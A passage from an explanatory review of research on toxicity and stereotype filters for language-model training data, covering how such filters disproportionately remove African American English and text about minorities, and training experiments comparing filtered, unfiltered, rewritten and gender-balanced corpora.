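Filters are probably mistaken less often than the sample's rate of nearly nine times out of ten. The researchers deliberately picked more sentences on which filters and guardrails disagreed, and flags on those sentences are probably the most likely to be wrong. For example, suppose readers would keep 70 per cent of sentences that both kinds of system flag and 95 per cent of disputed ones. If disputed sentences make up 40 per cent of everything the filters flag, readers would keep 80 per cent overall, but they would keep 90 per cent of a sample in which 80 per cent are disputed.

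Two annotators are also too few to represent the range of opinion on what is harmful. They agreed 85 per cent of the time, but their agreement statistic implies that they would have agreed about 72 per cent of the time by chance, because both usually chose to keep the sentence. The audit's limitations section describes the annotation as a first pass, not a reusable benchmark.

A decision to keep a sentence does not mean it is harmless. The annotators wanted to keep some hostile political statements because deleting them would remove a viewpoint from the corpus. They wanted to keep some advertisements for sex work because removing them would make sex workers less visible, but they would have deleted others as degrading. These decisions depend on what a corpus should contain, which a toxicity label does not determine.

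Some errors were still clear. Dolma's classifier flagged a medical sentence explaining how doctors scrape a wart to examine it. The filters may also have missed abuse, since 2,948 sentences passed all four even though MD-Judge placed them in its category for toxicity and harmful portrayals of groups.

### Filters that favour minorities or work as intended

A filter can increase a disadvantaged group's share of a corpus. In Stranisci and Hardmeier's test, the quality filter trained on OpenWebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to, removed 45 per cent of mentions of Western men but 33 per cent of mentions of women. Women's share of all mentions rose from 21.5 to 24.7 per cent. That gain is about ten times as large as the loss from the C4 word list, so applying both filters might still raise women's share.

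The same filter kept 55 per cent of all sentences but 69 per cent of those that the word lists and toxicity classifiers had flagged, so flagged text made up a larger share of the corpus after filtering.

Three of the 16 filters that Deas and colleagues tested did not disfavour the AAE documents. Two of these were classifiers trained to recognise text like Wikipedia's, which is surprising because Wikipedia contains very little AAE. Many of the documents were probably not in AAE, which makes both this exception and the general result hard to interpret. The Hatebase list flagged transgender people less often than cisgender people, apparently because it contains few words associated with transgender people. It also flagged 15.1 per cent of Western Europeans, twice the rate for people from other regions.

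Filters can also remove text that their users want removed. Deas and colleagues' readers found a higher proportion of inappropriate and stereotyped text among the AAE documents that C4's word list deleted than among those it kept. The list, which removes over a third of apparent AAE, therefore also deletes some caricatures of AAE speakers, but it misses many others. The readers judged that 24.5 per cent of the remaining AAE texts reinforced stereotypes, including some whose writers had disguised listed words with asterisks. However, the three readers agreed no more often than chance about which texts were stereotyped, so these judgements reflect individual opinions more than a shared standard.

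### Images with captions

Developers filter images too. Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024), in *Who's in and who's out?*, audited CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion web images with their descriptions. Developers usually filter such data with CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns pictures and sentences into lists of numbers so that a program can compare them. The filter scores how closely each picture matches its description, and the version in this study keeps the best-matching 30 per cent of pairs. The filter is meant to discard pictures with useless descriptions, so CLIP serves as a quality filter, not a bias detector.

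Hong and colleagues used automated tools to infer who or what each pair showed. The filter excluded pairs relating to LGBTQ+ people, older women and younger men at higher rates. It was more likely to keep data from Western countries than from elsewhere, and it kept stock photographs and material from British and American news sites at especially high rates. Some of the groups it excluded most were already scarce in the unfiltered collection, a pattern the researchers call "exclusion amplification".

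One possible cause is that CLIP matches pictures to words less accurately for some groups. Earlier work had found that it misclassified images of Black people as non-human more often than images of others. If so, CLIP would give some correct descriptions low scores. But descriptions may also be worse on some kinds of website, and the exclusion rates alone do not distinguish these two causes. A separate filter for sexual content, which CommonPool's makers had applied earlier, left many explicit images in place.

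### From a lost document to a biased model

Dodge and colleagues wrote that models trained on C4 would perform poorly on text from and about minorities, but they did not train a model to check. They also tested an existing model that other researchers had built on C4, using 294,000 questions that each required a choice between two ethnicities. The model tended to link "Jewish" with positive answers and "Arab" with negative ones. In C4, 73.2 per cent of the emotionally charged words near "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7 per cent near "Arab". They point out that this match does not show that the text caused the model's bias.

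An audit also cannot show whether removing a text harms the people affected. Lucy and colleagues note that some authors would rather keep their writing out of a company's model, so removing it benefits them.

*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) casts doubt on the assumption that a group's smaller share of the data must produce a more biased model. The researchers used seven datasets on subjects such as income, credit risk, reoffending and chest disease, and altered the training data in controlled ways while leaving the test data intact. To create underrepresentation, they deleted some or all of the disadvantaged group's records. To create label bias, they changed some of that group's favourable labels to unfavourable ones, such as by marking good borrowers as bad. They also varied how easily a model could guess a person's group from other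 information, such as an occupation that hints at gender.

Ceccon and colleagues measured harm partly by the gap between groups in how often the model correctly made a positive decision. In the credit data, this is how much more often it approves creditworthy applicants over 25 than creditworthy younger ones. Underrepresentation led to less discrimination than earlier research had assumed. Biased labels were worse, and could be especially harmful when the model could also infer which group a person belonged to.

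These results may not carry over to language models, because the experiment used classifiers for tabular data and medical images. A credit model trained only on older borrowers can still learn that a steady income predicts repayment, which may also hold for younger borrowers. But a language model trained on little AAE cannot learn all of the dialect's grammar from other varieties of English.

Tagging harmless African American English as toxic, instead of deleting it, keeps it in the corpus but adds false labels, which did more damage in these experiments than missing data.

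## Training experiments with toxicity filters

Researchers test a filter's effect on language models by training one model on filtered text and another on unfiltered text, then comparing the two. They have measured three outcomes: how often the models write toxic text, how strongly they favour stereotypes, and whether they handle text by and about different groups equally well. A filter can improve one of these outcomes and worsen another, but most experiments measure only one or two.

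### Less toxic output

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) trained four versions of a 1.4-billion-parameter model. They trained one on all of C4. For the other three, they scored every document with Perspective and removed those scoring above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05, which left 85, 57 and 22 per cent of the documents. Each model wrote 25 continuations for each of 100,000 openings taken from the web. When the opening was harmless, the unfiltered model wrote at least one toxic continuation 44 per cent of the time, and the most strictly filtered model 17 per cent. When the opening was toxic, the rates were 87 and 41 per cent.

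These filters were severe. Only 0.6 per cent of C4's documents score 0.5 or more, the usual cutoff for toxicity, so over 99 per cent of the documents the strictest filter deleted were not toxic by that measure. Filtering the output worked better and did not require training a new language model. The researchers let the unfiltered model write up to four continuations and returned the first that a separate classifier labelled safe, or the least toxic if none passed. This reduced the two figures to 5 and 31 per cent.

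Because Perspective both selected the training text and scored the results, Welbl and colleagues also had people rate 300 outputs for each method. The raters also found less toxicity after filtering. But after the strongest interventions, they judged most of the outputs that Perspective scored above 0.75 to be harmless. Among outputs of the most strictly filtered model that scored above 0.5, 30 per cent contained the word "gay", so lowering the scores further would partly have meant removing mentions of gay people.

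A filter that did not use Perspective also reduced toxic output. In *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration*, Ngo, Raterink and colleagues (2021) wrote short slogans typical of the views they wanted to remove, such as white supremacy. A 1.5-billion-parameter model then calculated how likely each slogan was to follow each document. If a racist slogan is a likely next sentence, the document probably shares its outlook. Their corpus was 366 gigabytes of web text, including C4. After filtering it with a word list, they deleted every document for which a slogan's log-likelihood exceeded −4, which removed 3.7 per cent. They trained 355-million-parameter models on the remainder. These models wrote less toxic text, by Perspective's scores, than models trained on unfiltered text or on text filtered only with the word list.

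Eleven of the company's staff checked a sample of documents. Of those proposed for removal, they judged 9 per cent harmful and 83 per cent harmless, while another 6 per cent discussed or opposed harmful views. The filter therefore flagged more than nine acceptable documents for each harmful one, although the sample seems to have covered the top tenth of scores, and the final cutoff was stricter. The filter found harmful text more reliably with slogans about politics than with slogans about sexism or homophobia, so it probably removed text expressing some prejudices more thoroughly than others. Ngo and colleagues did not compare the models' performance across groups.

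### Perplexity and whose text becomes harder to predict

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. As the model reads, it gives each possible next token a probability. If the tokens that actually follow have a geometric mean probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10, as though the model were guessing among ten equally likely options. Many papers report the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, so a loss of 2.30 corresponds to a perplexity of 10. Some kinds of text are harder for any model to predict, so it is more informative to compare two models on the same text.

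The strictest filter in the experiment by Welbl and colleagues raised perplexity from about 10 to 12 on the least toxic C4 documents and from about 14 to 34 on the most toxic. The increase on toxic text is desirable for a developer, but the filters also affected harmless text unequally. On Wikipedia sentences about actors, the unfiltered model predicted text about women and men equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412, but the filtered models did worse on text about women. Among ethnic groups, text about Hispanic Americans was the easiest to predict before filtering, and predictions for it worsened the most. On tweets, the unfiltered model already had a perplexity of about 250 for African American English (AAE) and 118 for white-aligned English, and filtering widened the gap.

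Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) found the same pattern with other methods in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*. They used labelled data from Civil Comments to make an existing model, GPT-2 medium (about 355 million parameters), less toxic in four ways, rather than filtering a pretraining corpus. The method closest to filtering was fine-tuning the model on non-toxic comments only, after dropping comments that between 10 and 50 per cent of annotators had called toxic. The others used a toxicity classifier or a second language model to steer text generation or choose among outputs.

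The test used harmless tweets in white-aligned English, tweets with the same meaning in African American English (AAE), and 1,000 harmless tweets containing words such as "gay" or "Muslim". Perplexity rose most on AAE and on the tweets naming minorities. One steering method multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on the white-aligned tweets and by 4.3 on those naming minorities. Strengthening another method raised the ratio of AAE perplexity to white-aligned perplexity from about 3 to nearly 400.

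Crowdworkers also noticed the difference when they compared continuations from the altered models with those from the original GPT-2, using 50 openings in each dialect. The altered models did worse on AAE openings in topic, fluency and style, and often changed the subject. Raters found every altered model except the fine-tuned one less fluent overall, so this evidence against filtering is weaker than the evidence against steering.

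Xu and colleagues attribute the gap to toxicity labels that are biased against African American English (AAE) and mentions of minorities. A filter trained on those labels leaves the model with fewer examples of such text, and AAE was already scarce. A steering method more directly lowers the probability of the words.

Word choice is a partly different explanation. An AAE tweet may contain profanity or a reclaimed slur where its white-aligned counterpart has a neutral word. A model that has learned to avoid that word will predict the tweet badly even if it still knows the dialect's grammar. Neither study separates the two effects. The model is worse for people who write that way in either case, but adding more AAE text would help only if the model lacks the grammar.

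A model that predicts a dialect less well does not necessarily respond to it with more abuse. When Welbl and colleagues used tweets as openings, Perspective rated at least one continuation as toxic for 22 per cent of AAE tweets and 14 per cent of white-aligned tweets, even after the strictest filter. Human raters gave the same model's continuations average toxicity ratings of 0.02 and 0.04 respectively on a scale from 0 to 1, a difference well within the margin of error. The gap in Perspective's results probably came largely from how Perspective scores text.

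### How a small loss gap can hide a large bias

A large gap in loss is good evidence that a model treats groups' text differently, but Welbl and colleagues warn that a small gap does not prove the reverse. They make the point with output filters. Suppose a filter accepts every text with a probability of at least ε. The filtered system then produces any given text at least ε times as often as the original model did. Loss per token is the negative logarithm of a text's probability divided by its length *n*, so filtering can raise it by no more than

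−ln(ε) ÷ *n*

A filter that discarded 99 of every 100 passages about actresses would keep a fraction ε = 0.01 of them. Since −ln(ε) is about 4.6, the loss on a 40-token passage would rise by at most 0.115 per token. The system would almost never write about actresses, yet its loss would barely change, because the penalty for choosing the topic is spread over all 40 tokens. The output filter that the researchers tested raised loss by between 0.09 and 0.13 for every group. Loss is too coarse a measure for these small, similar increases to rule out a filter as biased as the hypothetical one.

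The proof applies only to filters on a model's output, but the researchers advise the same caution about filtered training data. A model trained on such data could also predict a group's text adequately when given it, yet seldom generate any. Detecting this requires counting how often such text appears in the model's open-ended output.

### Producing toxicity and recognising it

Filtering can also make a model worse at recognising toxic text. For *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), Longpre, Yauney and colleagues trained 28 models, each with 1.5 billion parameters, on differently filtered versions of C4 and the Pile (a mixture of 22 sources such as books, papers and web pages). In the toxicity experiments, they removed documents that scored above one of five Perspective thresholds. They also tried C4's word list and an "inverse" filter that removed the least toxic documents.

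The researchers measured toxic output with three sets of prompts, one of which concerned gender, race and religion. To test how well each model recognised toxic text, they fine-tuned it on labelled examples from standard datasets of offensive and hateful text, then scored it on new examples. The table gives the results for C4 as average percentage changes from the unfiltered model.

| Documents removed from C4 | Data kept | Toxic output | Recognition of toxicity |
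|---|---|---|---|
| Least toxic (below 0.06) | 92.2% | +15.6% | +1.4% |
| None | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Above 0.95 | 97.7% | 0.0% | −0.7% |
| Above 0.9 | 94.9% | −9.0% | −0.9% |
| Above 0.7 | 85.8% | −23.8% | −1.6% |
| Above 0.5 | 75.8% | −35.0% | −1.8% |
| Above 0.3 | 60.8% | −52.1% | −5.2% |
| Containing a listed word | 78.6% | −25.6% | −1.8% |

Each stricter threshold made the models worse at recognising toxicity, though the decline was small until the strictest threshold. The pattern was the same with the Pile. Welbl and colleagues had found a similar effect. A toxicity classifier built on their most strictly filtered model reached an F1 score of 0.73, compared with 0.78 for one built on the unfiltered model.

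The same threshold can remove very different shares of the data in different experiments. A cutoff of 0.5 removed about 24 per cent of the data in Longpre and colleagues' experiment, but only 0.6 per cent of the C4 documents in the earlier experiment scored that high. This is partly because Longpre and colleagues started from a version of C4 that still contained pages with listed words. Toxic documents were also two and a half times as long as others, so they made up a larger share of the data than of the documents.

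The loss on difficult cases was larger than the average of 5.2 per cent. The hardest of the four tests used hate speech that people had written to fool a classifier. With the strictest filter, the score on this test fell from 84.2 to 75.6, so the model's shortfall from a perfect score grew by about half. Developers now build detectors from language models. If they use a filtered model to clean the next corpus, it has learned less about what it is supposed to find, and in these experiments fine-tuning on labelled examples did not fully make up for that.

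If the weakened detector mainly misses toxic text, more of it enters the next corpus, and a model trained on that corpus should recognise toxicity better than the weakened detector did. The loop would then partly correct itself, though the new model would also write more toxic text. There is no such correction if the detector mainly flags harmless text. The published scores don't separate these two kinds of error or break them down by group. A developer can avoid the problem by keeping two models, a filtered one for writing text and an unfiltered one for detecting toxicity. Longpre and colleagues go further and recommend the inverse filter for models meant to recognise toxicity, since it gave the best result on every test.

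Unlike toxicity filtering, removing low-quality pages from C4 made the models' output 7 to 11 per cent more toxic. The quality classifier favoured text resembling books and Wikipedia, and books contain a lot of profanity and sex. When a developer uses both kinds of filter, the quality filter may therefore undo some of the toxicity filter's effect.

### Less toxicity or simply less text?

Filtering also shrinks a corpus, and a model trained on less text may be worse at everything. The model that Welbl and colleagues trained with their strictest filter predicted text only about as well as an unfiltered model less than a third its size. Without a comparison model trained on a random 22 per cent of C4, it is hard to tell how much of the damage to predictions of minority groups' text was caused by what the filter removed and how much by the shortage of data. The damage was unequal, which suggests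 that the selection mattered, but random deletion might also do more harm to groups with little text.

Evidence on general ability is mixed. Longpre and colleagues found that answers to questions unrelated to toxicity got 2.7 per cent worse with the strictest filter, and they acknowledge that the lost data may be the cause. But the inverse filter improved the answers by 1.7 per cent while removing 8 per cent of the corpus, which lost data cannot explain. Ngo and colleagues found that their unfiltered model predicted benchmark text best. They suspected that its knowledge of hate speech helped, since 2.3 per cent of one benchmark's examples contained a listed word. But when they removed such examples from the tests, the lead of smaller models trained on unfiltered text did not shrink.

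*Dolma* (2024) found the reverse. It used toxicity classifiers to filter sentences from web pages and trained models with 1.2 billion parameters. A threshold of 0.4 removed 5.5 to 7.3 per cent of the text, and one of 0.0004 removed 29 to 35 per cent. The stricter filter gave better benchmark results, but *Dolma* used the looser one to keep enough text. A threshold as low as 0.0004 removes much text that nobody would call toxic, so the stricter filter may have worked as a quality filter. Both filters also deleted only the flagged sentences, not whole documents.

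### Stereotyping

None of the experiments so far measured stereotyping directly. Longpre and colleagues came closest by testing models on openings about gender, race and religion. The share of toxic continuations fell from 3.9 to 1.2 per cent with the strictest filter, but this measure would have missed stereotypes expressed politely.

Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) tested the link in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* and included the control that earlier work lacked. They trained a small model to fill in missing words, using about 100 million words of children's books, subtitles, conversation and Wikipedia. Existing classifiers for toxicity and hate speech flagged 3.39 per cent of the sentences. To measure stereotyping, they gave the model pairs of sentences, one stereotyped and one not, and counted how often it gave the stereotyped one the higher probability, with 50 per cent indicating no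 bias either way.

Deleting the flagged sentences clearly reduced the model's preference for stereotypes and slightly lowered its language ability. As a control, deleting the same number of non-toxic sentences lowered ability by a similar amount but reduced stereotyping less. The control matters because more capable models tend to score as more stereotyped, with a correlation of 0.75 across 16 standard models. Anything that damages a model can therefore look like a reduction in bias, but the control makes that explanation unlikely here.

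The researchers also had Llama 3.3, a much larger model, rewrite the toxic sentences without changing their meaning. This raised ability slightly but hardly reduced stereotyping. Trhlik and colleagues suspect that the rewrites added Llama's own style and biases to the corpus. Another possibility is that a faithful rewrite removes the insult but keeps the stereotype.

This is the best direct evidence that a toxicity filter can reduce stereotyping, but the model is tiny by current standards and the researchers recommend confirming such results on larger ones. The filter could reduce stereotyping without being good at recognising stereotypes, because insults and stereotypes often occur in the same sentences. The experiment did not test whether the model became worse at handling any group's language.

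### Adding toxic text on purpose

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether toxic text in the pretraining data makes post-training more effective. They trained Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on a fixed amount of C4 plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. They varied 4chan's share of the data from 0 to 25 per cent in steps of 5 and trained each version twice.

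Before any further treatment, models trained on more toxic data were more toxic, as would be expected from the earlier experiments, but after treatment the order reversed. The table compares the model trained only on C4 with the one trained with 10 per cent 4chan text, the best share in most tests. It gives Perspective scores from 0 to 100 on two sets of openings, the first of which includes hostile statements about 13 minority groups.

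| Treatment after pretraining | C4 only | With 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 / 31.2 | 49.5 / 46.1 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 / 31.0 | 29.1 / 24.8 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 39.3 / 28.0 | 37.6 / 25.8 |
| Training on preferred answers | 38.9 / 29.7 | 27.5 / 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 / 24.8 | 16.3 / 20.1 |

Steering means finding the parts of the network whose activity best separates toxic from harmless text and shifting that activity while the model writes. Strong steering cut the toxicity scores much further but also made the models worse at predicting ordinary text, particularly the one trained on 4chan, so weak steering gives a fairer comparison. With weak steering, the 4chan model had a loss of 2.65, better than the C4 model's 2.72 under medium steering, and still wrote less toxic text.

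Their explanation is that a network has to store more concepts than it has dimensions, so concepts overlap, and rare ones overlap the most. In a toy network with four dimensions and twelve patterns, adding examples of a rare pattern separated it from the others. By analogy, a model trained on little abusive text represents toxicity in a way that overlaps with unrelated ideas, so suppressing toxicity disturbs them too. As evidence, simple classifiers applied to the models' internal activity identified toxic text slightly more accurately in the 4chan model.

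Adding 4chan posts is not quite the same as leaving a corpus unfiltered, because the posts are concentrated abuse from one forum, whereas a filter on ordinary web text also removes medical pages, slang and reclaimed slurs. The experiment therefore supports keeping some real abuse but provides little evidence about a detector's mistakes. Li and colleagues used Perspective for all the scores and did not test dialect or stereotypes.

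### Deleting harmful text or rewriting it

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) draw a seemingly opposite conclusion, that safety has to begin with cleaner pretraining data. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on a mixture of educational web pages, mathematics, code and synthetic text. Two detectors, a small classifier and a language model with written instructions, rated web text for harm from 0 to 5, and the researchers used the higher rating.

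They then measured how often each model complied with harmful requests. Every model had first received ordinary safety training and then fine-tuning on school mathematics, which tends to weaken safety training. The model pretrained on raw text complied with 38.8 per cent of the requests. The one pretrained only on text rated 0 complied with 43.8 per cent, so deletion alone increased compliance.

The improvement came from the text that replaced the harmful material. The researchers had Llama 3.1 rewrite moderately harmful pages in forms such as lessons and podcasts. In one example, a caption about a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains racism to a child. Adding the rewritten pages reduced compliance to 33.6 per cent. Dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request brought it to 25.1 per cent, and essays explaining why such requests are wrong to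 20.0 per cent. Tags on harmful text, combined with a search method that used them, reduced it further.

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by members of the same team, varied the timing. The researchers trained models of the same size on only safe text for the first 0, 20, 60 or 100 per cent of 600 billion tokens, and then on the mixture with rewritten pages and refusals. Before any later training, and with the usual way of generating text, the models that switched at 20 or 60 per cent were the safest, and the one that never switched was the least safe. Models that switched earlier also refused fewer harmless requests. These results compare deletion with rewriting and do not include a model trained on raw text.

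Rewriting carries a risk for minority groups that neither experiment examined. If a detector wrongly rates a harmless page in AAE as harmful, Llama would probably rewrite it as a lesson in standard English, keeping the information but losing the dialect. If the detector gives the page a higher rating, the page could become a dialogue that teaches the model to refuse.

### How far the results conflict

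Much of the disagreement comes from when the researchers measured and what they counted. In models straight from pretraining, filtering reduced toxic output in every experiment that compared filtered with unfiltered text, and Li and colleagues confirm this with their untreated models. The benefits of toxic text appeared only after steering or further training. Maini and colleagues also tested after later training and found that a model that had never seen harmful text did worse than one trained on raw data. Both experiments are evidence against relying on deletion alone, although the papers' titles suggest opposite advice.

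The two groups differ on what to do instead, and neither tested the other's approach. One added raw abuse and counted toxic words, while the other added explanations and refusals and counted how often the model complied with requests for things such as malware or fraud. Polite instructions for a scam are harmful compliance but not toxic language, so a model can improve on one measure and get worse on the other. To settle the question, researchers could train models with the same passages deleted, left raw or rewritten, and apply both tests to each model.

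*Deep Ignorance* (2025) complicates the case against deletion. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text related to biological weapons from the training data of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, and 10,000 steps of fine-tuning designed to restore the knowledge failed to do so. They hypothesize that filtering works durably on precise facts, which a model can learn only from a few documents, but not on general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to obey, which need no particular facts. This would reconcile the experiments, but they have not tested it directly.

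If the hypothesis is right, a detector that wrongly deletes documents in a rare dialect would do lasting damage to the model's ability to handle that dialect, while the toxicity the detector was meant to remove could return with a little fine-tuning. The dialect's grammar is closer to specialised knowledge than to a tendency, since a model can learn it only from the few documents that contain it.

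The 2025 and 2026 experiments cannot confirm this, because none compared how well the models handled different groups' language. The evidence on that question still comes mainly from the 2021 studies, whose largest model had 1.4 billion parameters, while Beam has 501 billion. Reflection also trained a separate safety model from Beam's pretrained version, then used it and a second model, trained for general ability, to teach the final model. Any gap between groups that filtering created in pretraining would have gone through these later stages before users encountered it.

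## Training experiments with stereotype filters and gender-balanced text

Toxicity filters can reduce stereotyping, but only as a side effect of removing insults. A developer could instead delete the stereotypes themselves and even out how often each group appears. This approach assumes that bias in the text causes bias in the model, so this section first covers studies that trace one bias, the link between gender and occupation, from a corpus into a model.

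### Gender and jobs, from corpus to model

The OLMo models suit this kind of study because the Allen Institute for AI, which makes them, publishes their training data. In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) sampled 100,000 documents for each of 220 occupations from Dolma, the corpus behind the first OLMo model. They counted male and female words in the sentences that named the occupation. Only 28 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones. They then gave the model openings such as "On a typical day, the [occupation] ..." and recorded whether it wrote about a man or a woman.

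The researchers measured how far each occupation was from an even gender split in the corpus and in the pretrained model's output. The average distance was 25 percentage points in the corpus (a 75 to 25 split) and 35 points in the model's output (85 to 15), so the model exaggerated the imbalance in its training text. These figures may overstate the exaggeration somewhat, because the researchers discarded responses that contained both male and female words.

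Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, looked at when stereotypes appear. They used CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, the same two benchmarks of paired sentences that Trhlik and colleagues used for their stereotype scores. One pair describes Italy as full of either "lazy" or "diligent" people. A score of 50 per cent again means no preference. For each pair, the researchers also measured how much more often the key words occur together in the corpus than they would by chance. If "nurse" appeared in one passage in 1,000 and "she" in one in ten, they would appear together by chance in one passage in 10,000. If they actually appeared together in one in 2,500, that would be four times the chance rate.

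At the start of training, the models' preferences were unrelated to these word counts. From step 2,000, models preferred a stereotype more strongly when its words were more closely associated in the corpus. In the smallest OLMo 2 model, the preference for stereotypes rose most sharply in the first 7 per cent of pretraining and then changed little, even during fine-tuning. This is a correlation, but the timing suggests that a model picks up stereotypes while it learns which words occur together.

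Fine-tuning can still change which gender a model assumes. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) asked four successive versions of OLMo 3 to write short life stories about workers in 15 occupations, without stating the workers' gender. Compared with the pretrained model, the odds that a story was about a woman were 2.31 times as high after fine-tuning on example answers, 2.77 times after training on preferred answers and 3.14 times after training on tasks with checkable solutions. At 3.14 times the original odds, an occupation that started with an even split would have women in 76 per cent of its stories. The first increase is hard to interpret because the pretrained model received a different prompt, but the odds kept rising across the three later versions, which all received the same one.

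Women became more common across occupations, but stereotypes about which jobs are men's and which are women's persisted. Thaler and colleagues found something similar in a fine-tuned version of the first OLMo, which over-represented women in most occupations but increased their share least in manual jobs. This is compatible with the stability that Yahia and colleagues report, because a model can write about women more often overall and still assign a higher probability to a female nurse than to a female mechanic.

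The fine-tuning text does not explain the shift towards women. In the OLMo 3 data, Gadhia and colleagues found that the surplus of female words was only 7.7 per cent, and most of the 15 occupations appeared mainly with men. Thaler and colleagues found that 61 per cent of the gender associations in their fine-tuning text were male. The evidence that a model's bias follows the gender balance of its text is therefore stronger for pretraining than for fine-tuning. But the most thorough test of removing stereotypes and balancing gender used fine-tuning.

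### A detector for stereotypes

Görge and colleagues ran that test in December 2025. Their detector first uses a word list to find sentences that mention a group. Qwen2.5, a language model with 7 billion parameters, then flags sentences that express a belief about how members of the group behave or what they are like. This step deliberately flags too many sentences. For each flagged sentence, a larger model, Llama 3.3, answers questions about the wording, such as whether it refers to a whole group or one person, and whether it describes a lasting trait or a single act. A formula fitted to human ratings turns the answers into a score from 0 to 1, and the developer deletes sentences that score above a threshold.

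The researchers compared this detector with three others on two sets of sentences. The first was 237 short sentences from StereoSet, written to be clearly stereotyped or clearly not. The second was 134 sentences from web pages, news and Wikipedia. The table gives the percentage that each detector classified correctly.

| Detector | StereoSet | Real text |
|---|---|---|
| ALBERT-V2, a small stereotype classifier | 93.4 | 58.2 |
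| Perspective's score for attacks on identity | 83.7 | 67.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 76.5 | 68.7 |
| Görge and colleagues, first step only | 93.4 | 68.7 |
| Görge and colleagues, both steps | 93.1 | 79.9 |

ALBERT-V2 was trained on StereoSet, which helps explain why it did well there and badly elsewhere. The real text was also unusually hard, because the researchers had run four detectors over 10,000 sentences and chosen many because the detectors disagreed on them. ALBERT-V2 would probably do better on a random sample.

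Accuracy also makes the detectors look better than they are, because human annotators found at least some stereotyping in only 31 of the 134 sentences. A detector that never flagged anything would have been right 77 per cent of the time. Only the two-step detector did better, by 3 percentage points, and the researchers had chosen its threshold to give the best result on these same sentences. Its advantage over a detector that flags nothing is that it finds stereotypes as well as clearing harmless text.

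Some of the detector's mistakes affect the groups it is supposed to protect. The plain statement "he's a muslim somali immigrant" scored 0.72, above the threshold of 0.63 that the researchers used on the full corpus. A sentence criticising racists and sexists scored 0.99. The detector also reads one sentence at a time, so it would miss a stereotype split across two sentences, where the first mentions women and the second insults their driving. The comparison gives one accuracy figure for all groups, and 31 stereotypes would be too few to measure the detector's bias for each group.

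### Replacing men with women

The Small Heap corpus contains 50 million tokens. Female words made up 28 per cent of its gendered words. The detector removed 13,452 (2.6 per cent) of about 510,000 sentences that mentioned gender.

The researchers then applied counterfactual augmentation by swapping words in the original sentences instead of adding altered copies, so the corpus did not grow. A simple version gave each eligible sentence a 50 per cent chance of a swap. A checked version skipped sentences about politics or history, used a language model to choose most of the replacement words, and rejected results that were ungrammatical or false. A person who reviewed 100 sentences judged 40 per cent of the simple version's decisions correct, compared with 77 per cent of the checked version's.

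The checked version altered about 80,000 sentences and brought the female share to roughly 42 per cent. The simple version altered about 190,000 and left the corpus 12 percentage points from an even split. The published score does not show which gender's words were in the majority, but they were probably women's, because turning about 178,000 male words into female ones would have produced an even split, and the simple version made at least one swap in each of its 190,000 sentences.

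Age and religion were much harder to balance than gender. Writers seldom mention someone's religion unless it is relevant, whereas a sentence often contains "he" or "she" for purely grammatical reasons. The simple version turned a "lutheran" credit union into a "satsangi" one, and the reviewer approved only 6 per cent of its decisions about religion. The checked version rejected so many swaps that the imbalances in age and religion shrank by only 6 to 7 per cent. The researchers therefore trained models only on the text they had balanced for gender.

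### The missing baseline

Görge and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. They used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones.

Many earlier studies fine-tuned a model on cleaned text and compared it only with the original model. That comparison cannot separate the effect of cleaning from that of fine-tuning, because further training on almost any text changes a model. As a second baseline, the researchers therefore fine-tuned another copy of each model on a similar amount of the uncleaned text, so that any difference between the two copies should come from the cleaning. As a third baseline, they used a version of the corpus in which other researchers had replaced gendered words with neutral ones.

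The table gives the results for the 8-billion-parameter model. RedditBias compares how predictable similar sentences about different groups are to the model. HONEST measures how often the model completes a sentence hurtfully. BBQ tests whether the model answers with a stereotype when the given text doesn't contain the answer. HellaSwag measures common sense, not bias.

| Benchmark (ideal score) | Original model | Uncleaned text | Neutral text | Simple swaps | Checked swaps |
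|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RedditBias (0) | −4.75 | −1.16 | −1.47 | −1.41 | −1.55 |
| HONEST (0) | 0.147 | 0.124 | 0.146 | 0.117 | 0.121 |
| CrowS-Pairs (0.5) | 0.641 | 0.603 | 0.641 | 0.631 | 0.625 |
| BBQ (0) | 0.112 | 0.016 | 0.155 | 0.056 | 0.077 |
| HellaSwag (1) | 0.600 | 0.536 | 0.549 | 0.540 | 0.546 |

Fine-tuning on text with the checked swaps gives better scores than the original model on all four bias benchmarks, but fine-tuning on uncleaned text does even better on RedditBias, CrowS-Pairs and BBQ. On RedditBias, the checked swaps reduce bias by two thirds and the uncleaned text reduces it by three quarters. The checked swaps do better only on HONEST, by 0.003.

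The results are similar for all three models. On the four standard bias benchmarks, models fine-tuned on the checked swaps showed less bias than the original models in 9 of 12 comparisons, but less than models fine-tuned on uncleaned text in only 4 of 12. A study without the second baseline would have reported a fairly consistent reduction in bias.

Some of these differences are tiny. The CrowS-Pairs scores are consistent with a test of 320 sentence pairs, and if so, 0.625 and 0.603 are only seven pairs apart. The results therefore mostly fail to show a benefit from cleaning, but they give little reason to think that it made the models more biased than training on uncleaned text did.

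The 8-billion-parameter model lost more than 5 points on HellaSwag after training on the checked swaps. It lost slightly more in the second baseline, after training on uncleaned text, so the drop came from fine-tuning rather than from removing bias.

### Men's jobs and women's jobs

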